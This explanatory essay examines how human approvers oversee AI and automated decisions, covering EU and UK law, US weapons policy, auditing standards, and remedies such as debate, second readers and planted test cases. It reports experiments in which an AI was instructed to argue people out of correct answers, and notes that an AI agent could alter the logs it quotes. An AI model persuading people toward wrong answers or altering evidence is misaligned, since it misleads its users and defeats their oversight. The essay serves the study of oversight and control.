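Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, credit scoring or asylum. According to the current text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the company that provides the system must enable overseers, "as appropriate and proportionate", to understand what the system can and cannot do, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system.

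The powers to reverse the output and stop the system give the overseer authority. The other three give her knowledge of the system, but none entitles her to evidence about the case from another source. A caseworker could know that AI summaries leave things out, watch for automation bias, and still have no transcript to read. Of the three, knowledge of the system's limitations is the most likely to lower *q*, the share of faults that she can't detect from her information. A provider might also claim that a warning in the manual is enough to make overseers aware of automation bias.

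The Act adds a duty for systems that identify people at a distance, for instance by comparing faces in a crowd with a database. Nobody may act on a match unless at least two competent people have "separately verified and confirmed" it. This rule comes closest to requiring a check of the evidence, because the two people can compare the photographs themselves. But software that searches a million faces returns those most like the suspect's, so an innocent person it picks out will tend to resemble the suspect, which may fool both verifiers. The Act's preamble also allows one of them to be the person operating the system. The duty does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is considered disproportionate under EU or national law, although a false match in those fields can lead to someone being detained.

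Article 14 does not yet apply. It was due to take effect in August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July, delayed it, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. It will now apply to stand-alone systems on the Act's high-risk list from 2 December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, and to AI built into regulated products from 2 August 2028.

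The delay gives a standards committee time to work out how providers can comply, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026). A provider that follows the published standards will be presumed to have met the law, so the standards may affect whether overseers can open the original records more than Article 14 itself does. Companies must already support the "AI literacy" of staff who use these systems.

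### When a score is the decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, already gives people the right not to be subject to "a decision based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A 2023 judgment about SCHUFA, a German company that scores how likely people are to repay loans, made it harder for companies to avoid this rule by having an employee sign each decision.

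A lender had refused a loan to a woman, known in the case as OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA what data it held and told it to erase some entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her that her score was 85.96 percent, according to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023), but called the details of the calculation a trade secret. It added that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. A company that sells AI recommendations could make the same defence.

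The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) did not accept it. The reasoning in the CJEU's *Case C‑634/21* (2023) runs as follows.

1. Article 22 applies if there is a decision, if it rests solely on automated processing, and if it significantly affects the person.
2. "Decision" is a broad term. The GDPR's preamble includes "a measure" that evaluates someone, and calculating a score can be one.
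3. SCHUFA produced the score automatically.
4. The lender "draws strongly" on the score. The German court had found that when a consumer asks a bank for a loan, an insufficient score leads to refusal "in almost all cases". The score therefore affects the applicant significantly.
5. So producing the score is itself an automated decision, although the bank formally makes the final one.

The Court also reasoned that if only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the bank could not, because it generally does not know how SCHUFA calculated it. To close this gap, the Court treated the scoring as prohibited unless a contract makes it necessary, a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. Even then, the person can ask for human intervention and contest the result.

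This is the closest EU law has come to the argument against relying on human approval. The Court gave more weight to the score, which in practice settled the outcome, than to the bank's formal authority to decide, much as Aghion and Tirole distinguish formal from real authority. But the test is how heavily the bank relied on the score, and a bank might refuse nearly every applicant with a low score because it checked the scores and found them sound. The 97 percent approval rate for Claude Code's permission prompts is similarly ambiguous, since users may have checked the requests before approving them.

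The explanation also goes to the applicant and not to the bank's employee, who learns nothing new about the score. The applicant could still catch errors, for example if the explanation mentions a debt she has already paid.

The judgment does not specify how much reliance counts as "strongly". Nathan Genicot notes in the Verfassungsblog article that the same score could be a decision when one bank uses it as a cut-off and only information when another weighs it against other factors. SCHUFA must tell people about automated decisions before it processes their data, but at that point it may not know how its customers will use the score. Genicot suggests treating every credit score as a decision. American law already requires credit agencies to disclose scores to consumers, however lenders use them.

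### How much human involvement is enough

SCHUFA and the lender were separate companies. If one organisation both runs the AI and employs the approver, a court would instead have to decide whether her involvement is enough to take the decision outside Article 22. European data protection authorities endorsed guidelines in 2018 that do not bind courts but require more than a token gesture. Under these guidelines, the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. That last condition concerns the approver's information, and someone who reads only an AI's summary would probably not meet it.

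Article 22 has been under negotiation. The European Commission proposed to rewrite it in a second omnibus bill, on data law. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the new version would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. The member states' negotiators restored that structure in April, according to the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026). Their compromise would still let a company use the contract exception where a human could have made the decision instead. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* welcomed the move away from the original proposal.

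The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Britain's version of Article 22, and the new rules on automated decisions took effect in February 2026. A decision counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling, which is the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics.

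"Meaningful" could well cover information, because a person who cannot tell whether the machine is wrong contributes little to the decision. But the Act does not state this explicitly, and it lets ministers define by regulation which cases count. The profiling factor also fits a credit score better than a summary. The Home Office's asylum tool, for example, summarises what an applicant said, which arguably does not evaluate the applicant. Failing the test has limited consequences, because the Act permits most solely automated decisions as long as people learn of them and can make their case, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

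### Human judgment in American weapons policy

The AI Act does not cover military systems. The main American rule for them is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon last reissued in January 2023. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, still described it as current policy in April 2026. The directive requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. It does not specify what level is appropriate or require a human to approve every shot.

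The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator". In a semi-autonomous weapon, a human selects the targets, but the machine may still find and identify possible targets and point them out to the operator. A weapon's category therefore depends on who makes the final selection, even if the machine supplied all the options and all the information about them.

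Unlike many rules of this kind, the directive regulates the display. To help operators make informed decisions, the interface must be readily understandable to trained users and give them transparent feedback on the system's status. This feedback would have been useful to the sailors on USS Gettysburg, who did not know that their own IFF was out. It would have done little for the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado, because the fault was most likely in the aircraft's transponder. The display could have correctly shown that the Patriot was working while still mislabeling the aircraft.

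### What Trump and Xi agreed

American and Chinese leaders have also promised human control, in increasingly broad terms.

| Date | Promise | Form |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | Written White House statement |
| September 2026 | AI "always under human control" | Chinese account of talks |
| November 2026 | Humans "always be involved in any military decisions" | Television interview |

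The first, quoted in Reuters' *Biden, Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons* (2024), reserves one specific decision for humans. The second comes from Stan's *‘Always under human control’* (2026), which covers Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington. China's official list of results from that visit, Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), includes a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, but no commitment on human control. China used the phrase again after Xi met Donald Trump in Shenzhen in November, as Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026).

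Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the broadest promise on CNBC the day after the Shenzhen meeting. According to Voice of America, it appeared in no written statement released after the talks. Bessent gave more than one version, as quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In one, humans are involved in any military decision made by "SI", the administration's abbreviation for "super intelligence". In another, "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". Neither version covers what the human would know, and a general who approved the start of a campaign would satisfy the second even if software then chose every target.

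China's phrase may require even less. Breaking Defense reported after an earlier United Nations vote that Beijing tends to count a weapon as autonomous only if it has no human oversight and cannot be shut off. If China interprets "human control" similarly, almost any weapon with an off switch would comply.

*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither government had explained by late November how the agreement would work. Trump also rejected global regulation of AI on the day of the meeting, according to *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (Euronews, 2026), so a detailed treaty does not look close. Diplomats can still use a vague promise as a starting point.

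### Target recommendations in current wars

Much of the AI that armies now use recommends targets without firing at them. The American military's Maven system began in 2017 to find objects of interest in drone footage, because analysts had more video than they could watch. ARI says the algorithm finds targets and humans decide what to do with them. Since Maven is not a weapon, the directive's rules on weapon displays may not apply to it.

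ARI cites press reports that American forces used Anthropic's Claude within Maven during the 2026 war with Iran and carried out strikes faster than human planners alone could have. ARI says the operations also produced targeting errors, though it does not show that AI caused them. It says it is unclear whether analysts have the capacity to assess the AI's recommendations properly. A group of senators pressed the Pentagon about civilian casualties in Iran in March.

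Responding to reports about AI-marked targets in Gaza, Israel's military told the Guardian in April 2024 that its systems were tools for analysts, and that its directives required analysts to examine targets independently and verify that they were lawful. As written, this requirement is stronger than most of the civilian rules because it covers the evidence as well as the approval. It is hard to reconcile with the anonymous claim that a review took about 20 seconds, unless most of the examination happened before that review. Outsiders cannot tell which account describes normal practice without records of what information analysts opened and how often they rejected a target.

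### Responsibility and the power to refuse

Mikey Dickerson, the first head of the U.S. Digital Service, a government technology office, argues in Military Times that a human whose only job is to approve a machine's actions is "not a safeguard but a design failure". Someone whose job is mostly doing nothing gradually loses focus and the skills needed to supervise the machine. He thinks the illusion of oversight is worse than no oversight, because it creates "confidence without control".

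Whether having an approver makes things worse depends on what the organisation would have done without her. Suppose she catches 18 percent of bad proposals, as in the earlier example. If the organisation would have used the same system anyway, that is a small gain. But if her presence leads managers to accept a system that makes over 22 percent more errors than they would otherwise have tolerated, more errors get through than with the better system and no approver. Dickerson offers no evidence of how often managers do this, though it is plausible that they would be tempted to.

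Defenders of these rules can concede that approvers miss a great deal and still argue that naming a human decider settles who is responsible, and that the power to refuse is worth having even when the approver's information is imperfect. Petrov's doubts about the Soviet warning system mattered only because the warning had to pass through him. Kahn calls the human in the loop a "false comfort", but she defends the American policy of appropriate human judgment partly because it leaves humans responsible. She expects militaries to assign blame for accidents with autonomous systems much as they do when a ship runs aground.

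Holding the approver responsible can also improve the information she gets. If her superiors hold her responsible for bad approvals and accept that she will sometimes refuse good proposals, she has a reason to demand better evidence, and anyone who wants her approval has a reason to supply it. An army weakens that incentive if it also punishes delay.

The responsibility defence is weakest where approvers lack the control that a ship's captain has. A captain who answers for a grounding also controls the crew's training and who stands watch, while an approver at a screen usually controls neither the display nor the deadline. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system they barely controlled. Blaming that person may protect those who could have provided better information. The defence is more convincing when it also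 holds accountable the people who chose the system and trained its users.

### Certification before purchase

In April 2026 ARI proposed that Congress place duties on the buyers and users of military AI. The first part of its plan would guarantee a human at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force against a target. ARI derives the figure partly from research on drivers of automated cars. In that research, drivers who had less than about three seconds could not form even a minimal understanding of the situation, and having more than about seven seconds helped little.

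Five seconds is enough to press a button and perhaps to notice an obvious contradiction. It does not help someone whose screen shows information that is wrong but consistent. ARI acknowledges that time is necessary but insufficient, and that the distinction between manual and automatic modes means little when an engagement lasts ten seconds or less. The plan also exempts defensive systems that must act without delay, which might well include Patriot, one of ARI's examples of failed oversight.

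The second part would do more to inform the approver. Before the Pentagon awarded a contract, the seller would have to show that its system met standards for privacy, robustness, oversight, verification and explainability. A required document called a model card would describe the training data and their gaps, the conditions in which the system had been validated, its known failures, and the uses for which it should not be deployed.

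Maven shows why this could help. Its image recognition had been trained on footage of the Middle East. When Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the system was of little use for tracking refugees there until the military added satellite images of Ukraine. A model card could have listed this gap, which an operator could not have seen on the screen.

Operators would learn from certification how a system tends to fail, but not whether it has failed in the case before them. Certifiers would also have to repeat the process whenever a supplier replaced the model, which AI companies now do every few months. A seller could meet the explainability standard with explanations that are merely persuasive, unless the certifier tested whether those explanations helped operators reject wrong recommendations.

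Recording a failure also does not ensure that operators hear about it. The Patriot crews of 2003 did not hear what earlier tests had found, and a model card would have helped them only if the Army had also been required to teach crews what was on it.

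## Giving the approver evidence the system does not control

Financial auditors have the same problem as an approver who depends on an AI for information. They have to judge whether a company's accounts are true, mostly from information the company supplies. Auditing has detailed rules for this, and the ideas behind them help in judging the remedies researchers have tested with AI.

### What auditors do with the company's own figures

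The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) regulates the auditors of companies listed in the United States. Its standard on audit evidence, *AS 1105*, requires auditors who use information from the company they audit to test whether it is accurate and complete, or to test the company's controls over it.

Accuracy and completeness need different tests. To test whether a company's reported sales are accurate, an auditor can pick entries in the sales ledger and look for the matching delivery notes. This can expose an invented sale but not a missing one, which has no entry to pick. To test completeness, she picks delivery notes in the warehouse and looks for the matching entries in the ledger. Likewise, a caseworker checking an AI summary for omissions has to start from the interview transcript.

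The standard also ranks evidence by how reliable it is. Evidence from a knowledgeable source independent of the company is generally more reliable than evidence from inside the company, and evidence auditors obtain directly is more reliable than evidence they obtain indirectly. An auditor who wants to know how much cash a company has can therefore write to its bank. Asking the company's staff is not enough on its own, and more evidence of the same type cannot make up for poor quality. By this standard, an AI's explanation of its own proposal is like an answer from the staff, and a longer explanation does not make up for the lack of independent evidence.

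Companies often give auditors documents from outsiders, such as electronic bank statements, and could alter them first. For fiscal years beginning on or after 15 December 2025, PCAOB's *Release No. 2025-004* (2025) requires auditors to find out where such information came from and how the company handled it. They must also test whether the company changed it, or test the controls meant to prevent changes. An AI agent that quotes a log or web page could also alter what it passes on, so its quotation counts as outside evidence only after someone compares it with the original.

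Auditors have weeks to test the information a company gives them, and they still sometimes do it badly. The PCAOB's *Inspection Observations Related to Auditor Use of Data and Reports* (2024) lists this testing among the common areas of deficiency. Testing the company's controls, like certifying an AI system before purchase, doesn't show whether a particular figure is right.

### A separate source of data

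A second sensor or record can correct faults in sensing and selection, the earliest links in the chain. In the catch-rate formula, it lowers *q*, the share of faults that the approver's information hides. It requires money and staff, and it helps only if it does not share the main system's fault and if its information reaches the approver. USS Sides had better information about the airliner than the Vincennes did, but the captain of the Sides assumed that the Vincennes, with its Aegis system, had more.

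An approver might reduce such deference by asking the holder of the second source for a specific reading before mentioning what the main system shows. Auditors' letters to banks suggest this approach.

Approvers can also misuse evidence they gather themselves. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) had people research online whether long answers from GPT-4 were correct. Participants were more confident in the answers afterward, even when the answers were wrong. They had read the AI's answer first, so they may have looked mainly for pages that agreed with it.

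### Judging first and seeing the AI's view afterwards

An approver who records her own judgment from the raw record before seeing the AI's recommendation does not start from the AI's framing. This does not correct the data, so it can raise only *c*, the share of visible faults that she catches.

In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) asked 278 people about four Amazon products, showing them an AI summary and some customer reviews in varying order. The summary influenced people more when it came first, while the reviews had a similar influence in either position. People often underestimated the summary's effect on them. If caseworkers respond in the same way, they should read the transcript before the summary. However, the participants had nothing real at stake, and the researchers had rewritten some of the summaries to reverse their tone.

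Designers can also make people think before they accept advice, a technique called cognitive forcing. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), 199 people had to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrates in photographs of meals and replace it. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly three-quarters of the time. Some people saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to either decide first, ask for the suggestion, or wait 30 seconds for it.

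| | Found the ingredient when the AI was wrong | Followed the AI when it was wrong | Found the ingredient overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 49% | – | 42% |
| Immediate suggestion | 8% | 64% | 56% |
| Forcing | 27% | 48% | 57% |

Forcing undid a little under half of the harm from wrong advice, and the three designs did not differ significantly. Overall accuracy hardly changed because, as *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) points out, forcing also made people less likely to follow correct advice. The figures imply that accuracy fell by roughly five points when the AI was right.

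People may not tolerate cognitive forcing. According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), users often found the designs that most reduced over-reliance frustrating or cumbersome. Forcing also does not always work. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment in which 373 people made psychiatric violence-risk decisions, and three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations.

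Committing to an answer first gives limited protection against an AI that can argue. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had 420 students answer 30 reasoning questions alone. An AI later gave each student a wrong answer to the question they had answered correctly with the most confidence (95 percent on average). After a conversation with the AI, 42 percent switched to the wrong answer, compared with 17 percent when the AI only stated its answer in one line. The researchers had instructed the AI to persuade, so an ordinary assistant might change fewer answers, but the difference is a reason to show an approver the AI's answer without letting the AI argue for it.

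The AI's judgment must also be kept independent of the approver's if it is to serve as a second opinion. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) compared doctors who saw an AI's diagnosis first with doctors who gave their own first. The two groups scored 85 and 82 percent, which was not a significant difference. The trial had no planted errors, so it reveals little about how the order affects doctors' ability to catch wrong advice. But the doctors who went first had to paste their diagnoses into the AI, with instructions that it analyse the case independently before considering them. In a sample of these cases, the AI's list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48 percent of the time, compared with 3 percent when it had not seen any diagnoses. A doctor could easily have taken this agreement as independent confirmation.

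In practice, approvers can also see the AI's assessment before they examine the case themselves. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes a worklist that showed radiologists, before they opened a scan, whether the AI had tagged it as normal. Some of them chose their reading software partly based on the tag.

### A second human

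Two people who read the same screen will both miss the faults it hides. In the earlier example, the screen hides the fault in 80 of 100 bad proposals, and the approver catches 90 percent of the other 20, or 18. If a second person also catches 90 percent of those 20, and the two make unrelated mistakes, together they catch 19.8. If the second person instead works from a separate record that reveals half of all the faults, including some that the screen hides, she can catch faults that her colleague cannot see. If she catches 90 percent of the faults in her record and her misses are unrelated to her colleague's, together they catch about 55.

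Breast screening programmes typically have two radiologists read each mammogram independently, with a further step to settle disagreements. Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, instead showed the second reader the marks that the first reader, either a radiologist or an AI, had made on the scan. The first reader was wrong in 446 of 1,760 readings, and the second corrected 213 of these errors, just under half. The second reader found 20 of the 52 cancers that the first had missed, but also turned 68 correct readings into wrong ones.

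These second readers had the whole mammogram in front of them, so withheld information cannot explain why they left more than half of the errors uncorrected. Some of the scans were hard to read, and the first reader's marks probably influenced the second readers. The study had no group of independent second readers, so it cannot show how much the marks mattered. The second readers were more likely to correct an equally wrong first reading if it came from the AI than if it came from a human, so they were not especially deferential to the AI. They also corrected more errors when they knew whether a human or an AI had gone first.

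Independent reading by two people roughly doubles the labour and adds the work of settling disagreements. Each reader takes a fresh look, but both will miss a tumour that does not show on the X-ray. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier experiments and reports mixed evidence that independent reading helps people find rare targets.

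### A second AI as opponent

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate, a method in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a human decides which is right. Debate is meant to correct problems with how a system selects and explains information. An opponent gains by revealing what the first system left out. Debate also goes further than a two-sided explanation from a single system, because each side can answer the other's claims.

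Researchers usually compare debate with *consultancy*, in which a single AI adviser argues for an answer the researchers assign, which is wrong about half the time. In 2023 Julian Michael and colleagues found that judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy when the AI or human experts could read a text that the judge could not see. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues found that debates between stronger models helped weaker judges. In consultancy, judges became less accurate as the adviser became stronger, because they agreed with it more often.

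Two later experiments recorded what human judges believed beforehand. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) asked 68 people about claims on COVID-19, a subject on which they held strong views. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) used less familiar scientific and technological subjects.

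| | Right before debate | Right after debate | Right before single adviser | Right after single adviser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues | 41.3% | 57.6% | 51.3% | 48.8% |

In Rahman and colleagues' experiment, the single adviser did the most damage when it was wrong and the judge's initial answer was right. These judges kept the right answer only 49.3 percent of the time.

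Debate is clearly better than a single adviser who is wrong half the time. But judges were right only 57.6 percent of the time on questions with two possible answers, which is not much better than guessing, and a deployed system would usually be right far more often than that adviser. Recchia and colleagues tested a more realistic case in another study, where the AI was right on 75 percent of the questions and people knew that it was usually right. Reading arguments for both answers made people more accurate when the AI was wrong, but gave no overall advantage. Debate, like forcing, therefore seems best suited to decisions where a wrong approval is worse than a wrong rejection.

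Several judges can do better than one if they vote separately. When Carro and colleagues combined individual judgments, weighted by confidence, the results were right 65.3 percent of the time after a debate, up from 45.8 percent before it. Other judges discussed the debate together, but this did not make them more accurate.

Replacing the human judge with an AI would make debate much cheaper, but the results are inconsistent. In the same study, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 84.8 to 90.4 percent but lowered that of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, from 72.3 to 47.5 percent. The opponent also has to engage with the proposal. In preliminary tests on programming problems, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) gave AI judges a second adviser that defended its own answer without seeing the first one's work. The second adviser did not help, and the smaller judge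 did worse with it.

An opponent can raise only the objections it can find. Models from different companies learn from much of the same text, and developers then train them in similar ways, so a false belief that is common in the text may end up in all of them. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten AI judges. If *n* judges have errors with an average correlation of *r*, they are worth about as much as

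*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

independent judges. For these ten, that is about 3.5. A hundred such judges would be worth 4.6, and no number of them could be worth more than 4.8.

Using a different kind of model may not help the approver much, and different evidence would probably help more. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that general language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a model built for grading. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* warns that a different architecture may not make models' mistakes diverse enough.

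### Random checks and planted cases

An organisation can adopt all of these remedies and still not know whether its approvers catch errors. It can find out by picking approved proposals at random and having someone examine the full raw record of each. The system being checked must not be able to predict which proposals will be picked or alter their records. If 300 checks find no bad approvals, probably fewer than 1 percent of approvals are bad. Random checks prevent little harm directly, since checking one approval in 20 will on average find only one bad approval in 20. They also fail if the raw record contains the same fault as the approver's screen.

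A faster method is to plant proposals that are known to be bad. Airports do something similar, called threat image projection. They insert pictures of guns or bombs into X-rays of real luggage and tell the screener afterwards. Many countries require this, according to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022). Airports also use it to identify screeners who miss too many of these images. If an approver catches 40 of 50 planted cases, she probably catches between 67 and 89 percent of cases of that kind.

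Planted cases can improve performance as well as measure it. People miss more targets when targets are rare. Becker and colleagues had students look for a letter T that appeared in a tenth of the displays. When the researchers added 50 displays that always contained a T, and told the students after each one that it had, the students found more of the real Ts without raising more false alarms. In a second experiment with two kinds of target, the benefit depended on how often the planted targets were of the same kind as the real ones. An organisation that plants only crude errors may therefore teach its approvers to look for crude errors. It should also plant errors that show only in the raw record, to measure more than *c*.

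Both methods let approvers learn when the AI was wrong, which they seldom can from their daily work. In the experiment by Jones and colleagues, the AI first argued for four right answers with some students and four wrong answers with others. It then tried to talk students out of the answer they were most confident in.

| | Switched after four right answers | Switched after four wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
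| Students learned the correct answer each time | 67% | 21% |
| Students got no feedback | 38% | 48% |

Students trusted the accurate AI more than the one that had been wrong every time only when they got feedback. But the accurate AI then misled two-thirds of the students who got feedback when it answered the final question wrong. A good record makes an AI's rare errors harder to catch, which is a reason to keep planting test cases after people have come to trust the system.

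Planted cases use staff time, and someone has to make sure that an approved one never takes effect. For decisions made in seconds, such as whether to fire a missile, the test should run in a simulator.

### A change to a power grid, with an hour and with a minute

Suppose a northern and a southern power line can each carry 1,000 megawatts. An AI system reports that the northern line is carrying 980 and the southern one 600, and proposes moving 250 megawatts from north to south. According to the screen, the lines would then carry 730 and 850. But the southern meter froze an hour ago, and that line is actually carrying 850, so the change would raise its load to 1,100. Protective equipment would disconnect it, its load would shift to the northern line, and that line would fail too.

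The information on the screen is consistent but wrong, so a careful engineer who sees nothing else will approve. The remedies help her much more if she has an hour to decide than if she has a minute.

| Remedy | With an hour | With a minute |
|---|---|---|
| Separate source | She phones the substation and asks for its own reading | Only an automatic comparison with a second meter is fast enough |
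| Judging first | She studies the meter history before opening the proposal | She has no time to form her own view |
| Second human | A colleague works out the load from what enters and leaves the substations | A colleague would read the same screen |
| Second AI | It argues against the change, using the meter history | It could flag a frozen reading, but she could not weigh a debate |
| Random checks and planted cases | Past results show her which faults she tends to miss | The same, if she practised beforehand |

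If the engineer has an hour, the phone call is probably the best of these. It takes a few minutes, and the answer of 850 contradicts the 600 on her screen. She should ask for the reading without mentioning 600, so that nobody at the substation assumes their own meter is wrong. The audit standard requires auditors to resolve conflicting evidence, and the engineer should do the same before she approves. The second AI would help if it could see that the southern reading had not changed for an hour, but it would have no reason to object if it received only the number 600.

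Suppose a power station has failed and the engineer has one minute to approve or reject the proposal. She can read it and perhaps compare two numbers, but both may come from the faulty system, so her approval adds little. Engineers make the useful decision weeks earlier, when they have plenty of time to set limits on what the system may propose.

The engineers could, for example, let the AI move no more than 100 megawatts at a time. The southern line would then rise from its true load of 850 to 950, which it can carry, and the northern line would drop to 880. This limit works even if nobody has noticed the frozen meter, because it does not depend on the reading. A rule that no line may exceed 1,000 megawatts would have allowed the original proposal, because the software would have applied it to the false figure of 600. The engineers could also block any proposal when the meters at the two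 ends of the receiving line disagree by more than 5 percent. Equipment separate from the AI should enforce both limits, because otherwise the same fault could disable the AI and its safeguards.

Limits can also block larger changes that could save a line. If the northern line were carrying 1,200 megawatts, moving the 100 allowed by the cap would leave it overloaded. The engineers therefore have to decide in advance what happens in that case, such as which customers lose power first. That decision needs human judgment more than the final approval does, and nobody can make it well in a minute.

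The engineer on duty may still know something that isn't in the software's data, such as that a repair crew is about to start work on the southern line. The screen could show her that one question instead of a general request for approval. The engineers must also choose what the system does if she doesn't answer in time.

The people who choose the limits may use AI to help. Its analysis could also be wrong, but at that stage they have time to compare it with other sources. They can then test the limits much as they would test an approver, by replaying old cases with frozen meters and counting how many bad proposals still get through.
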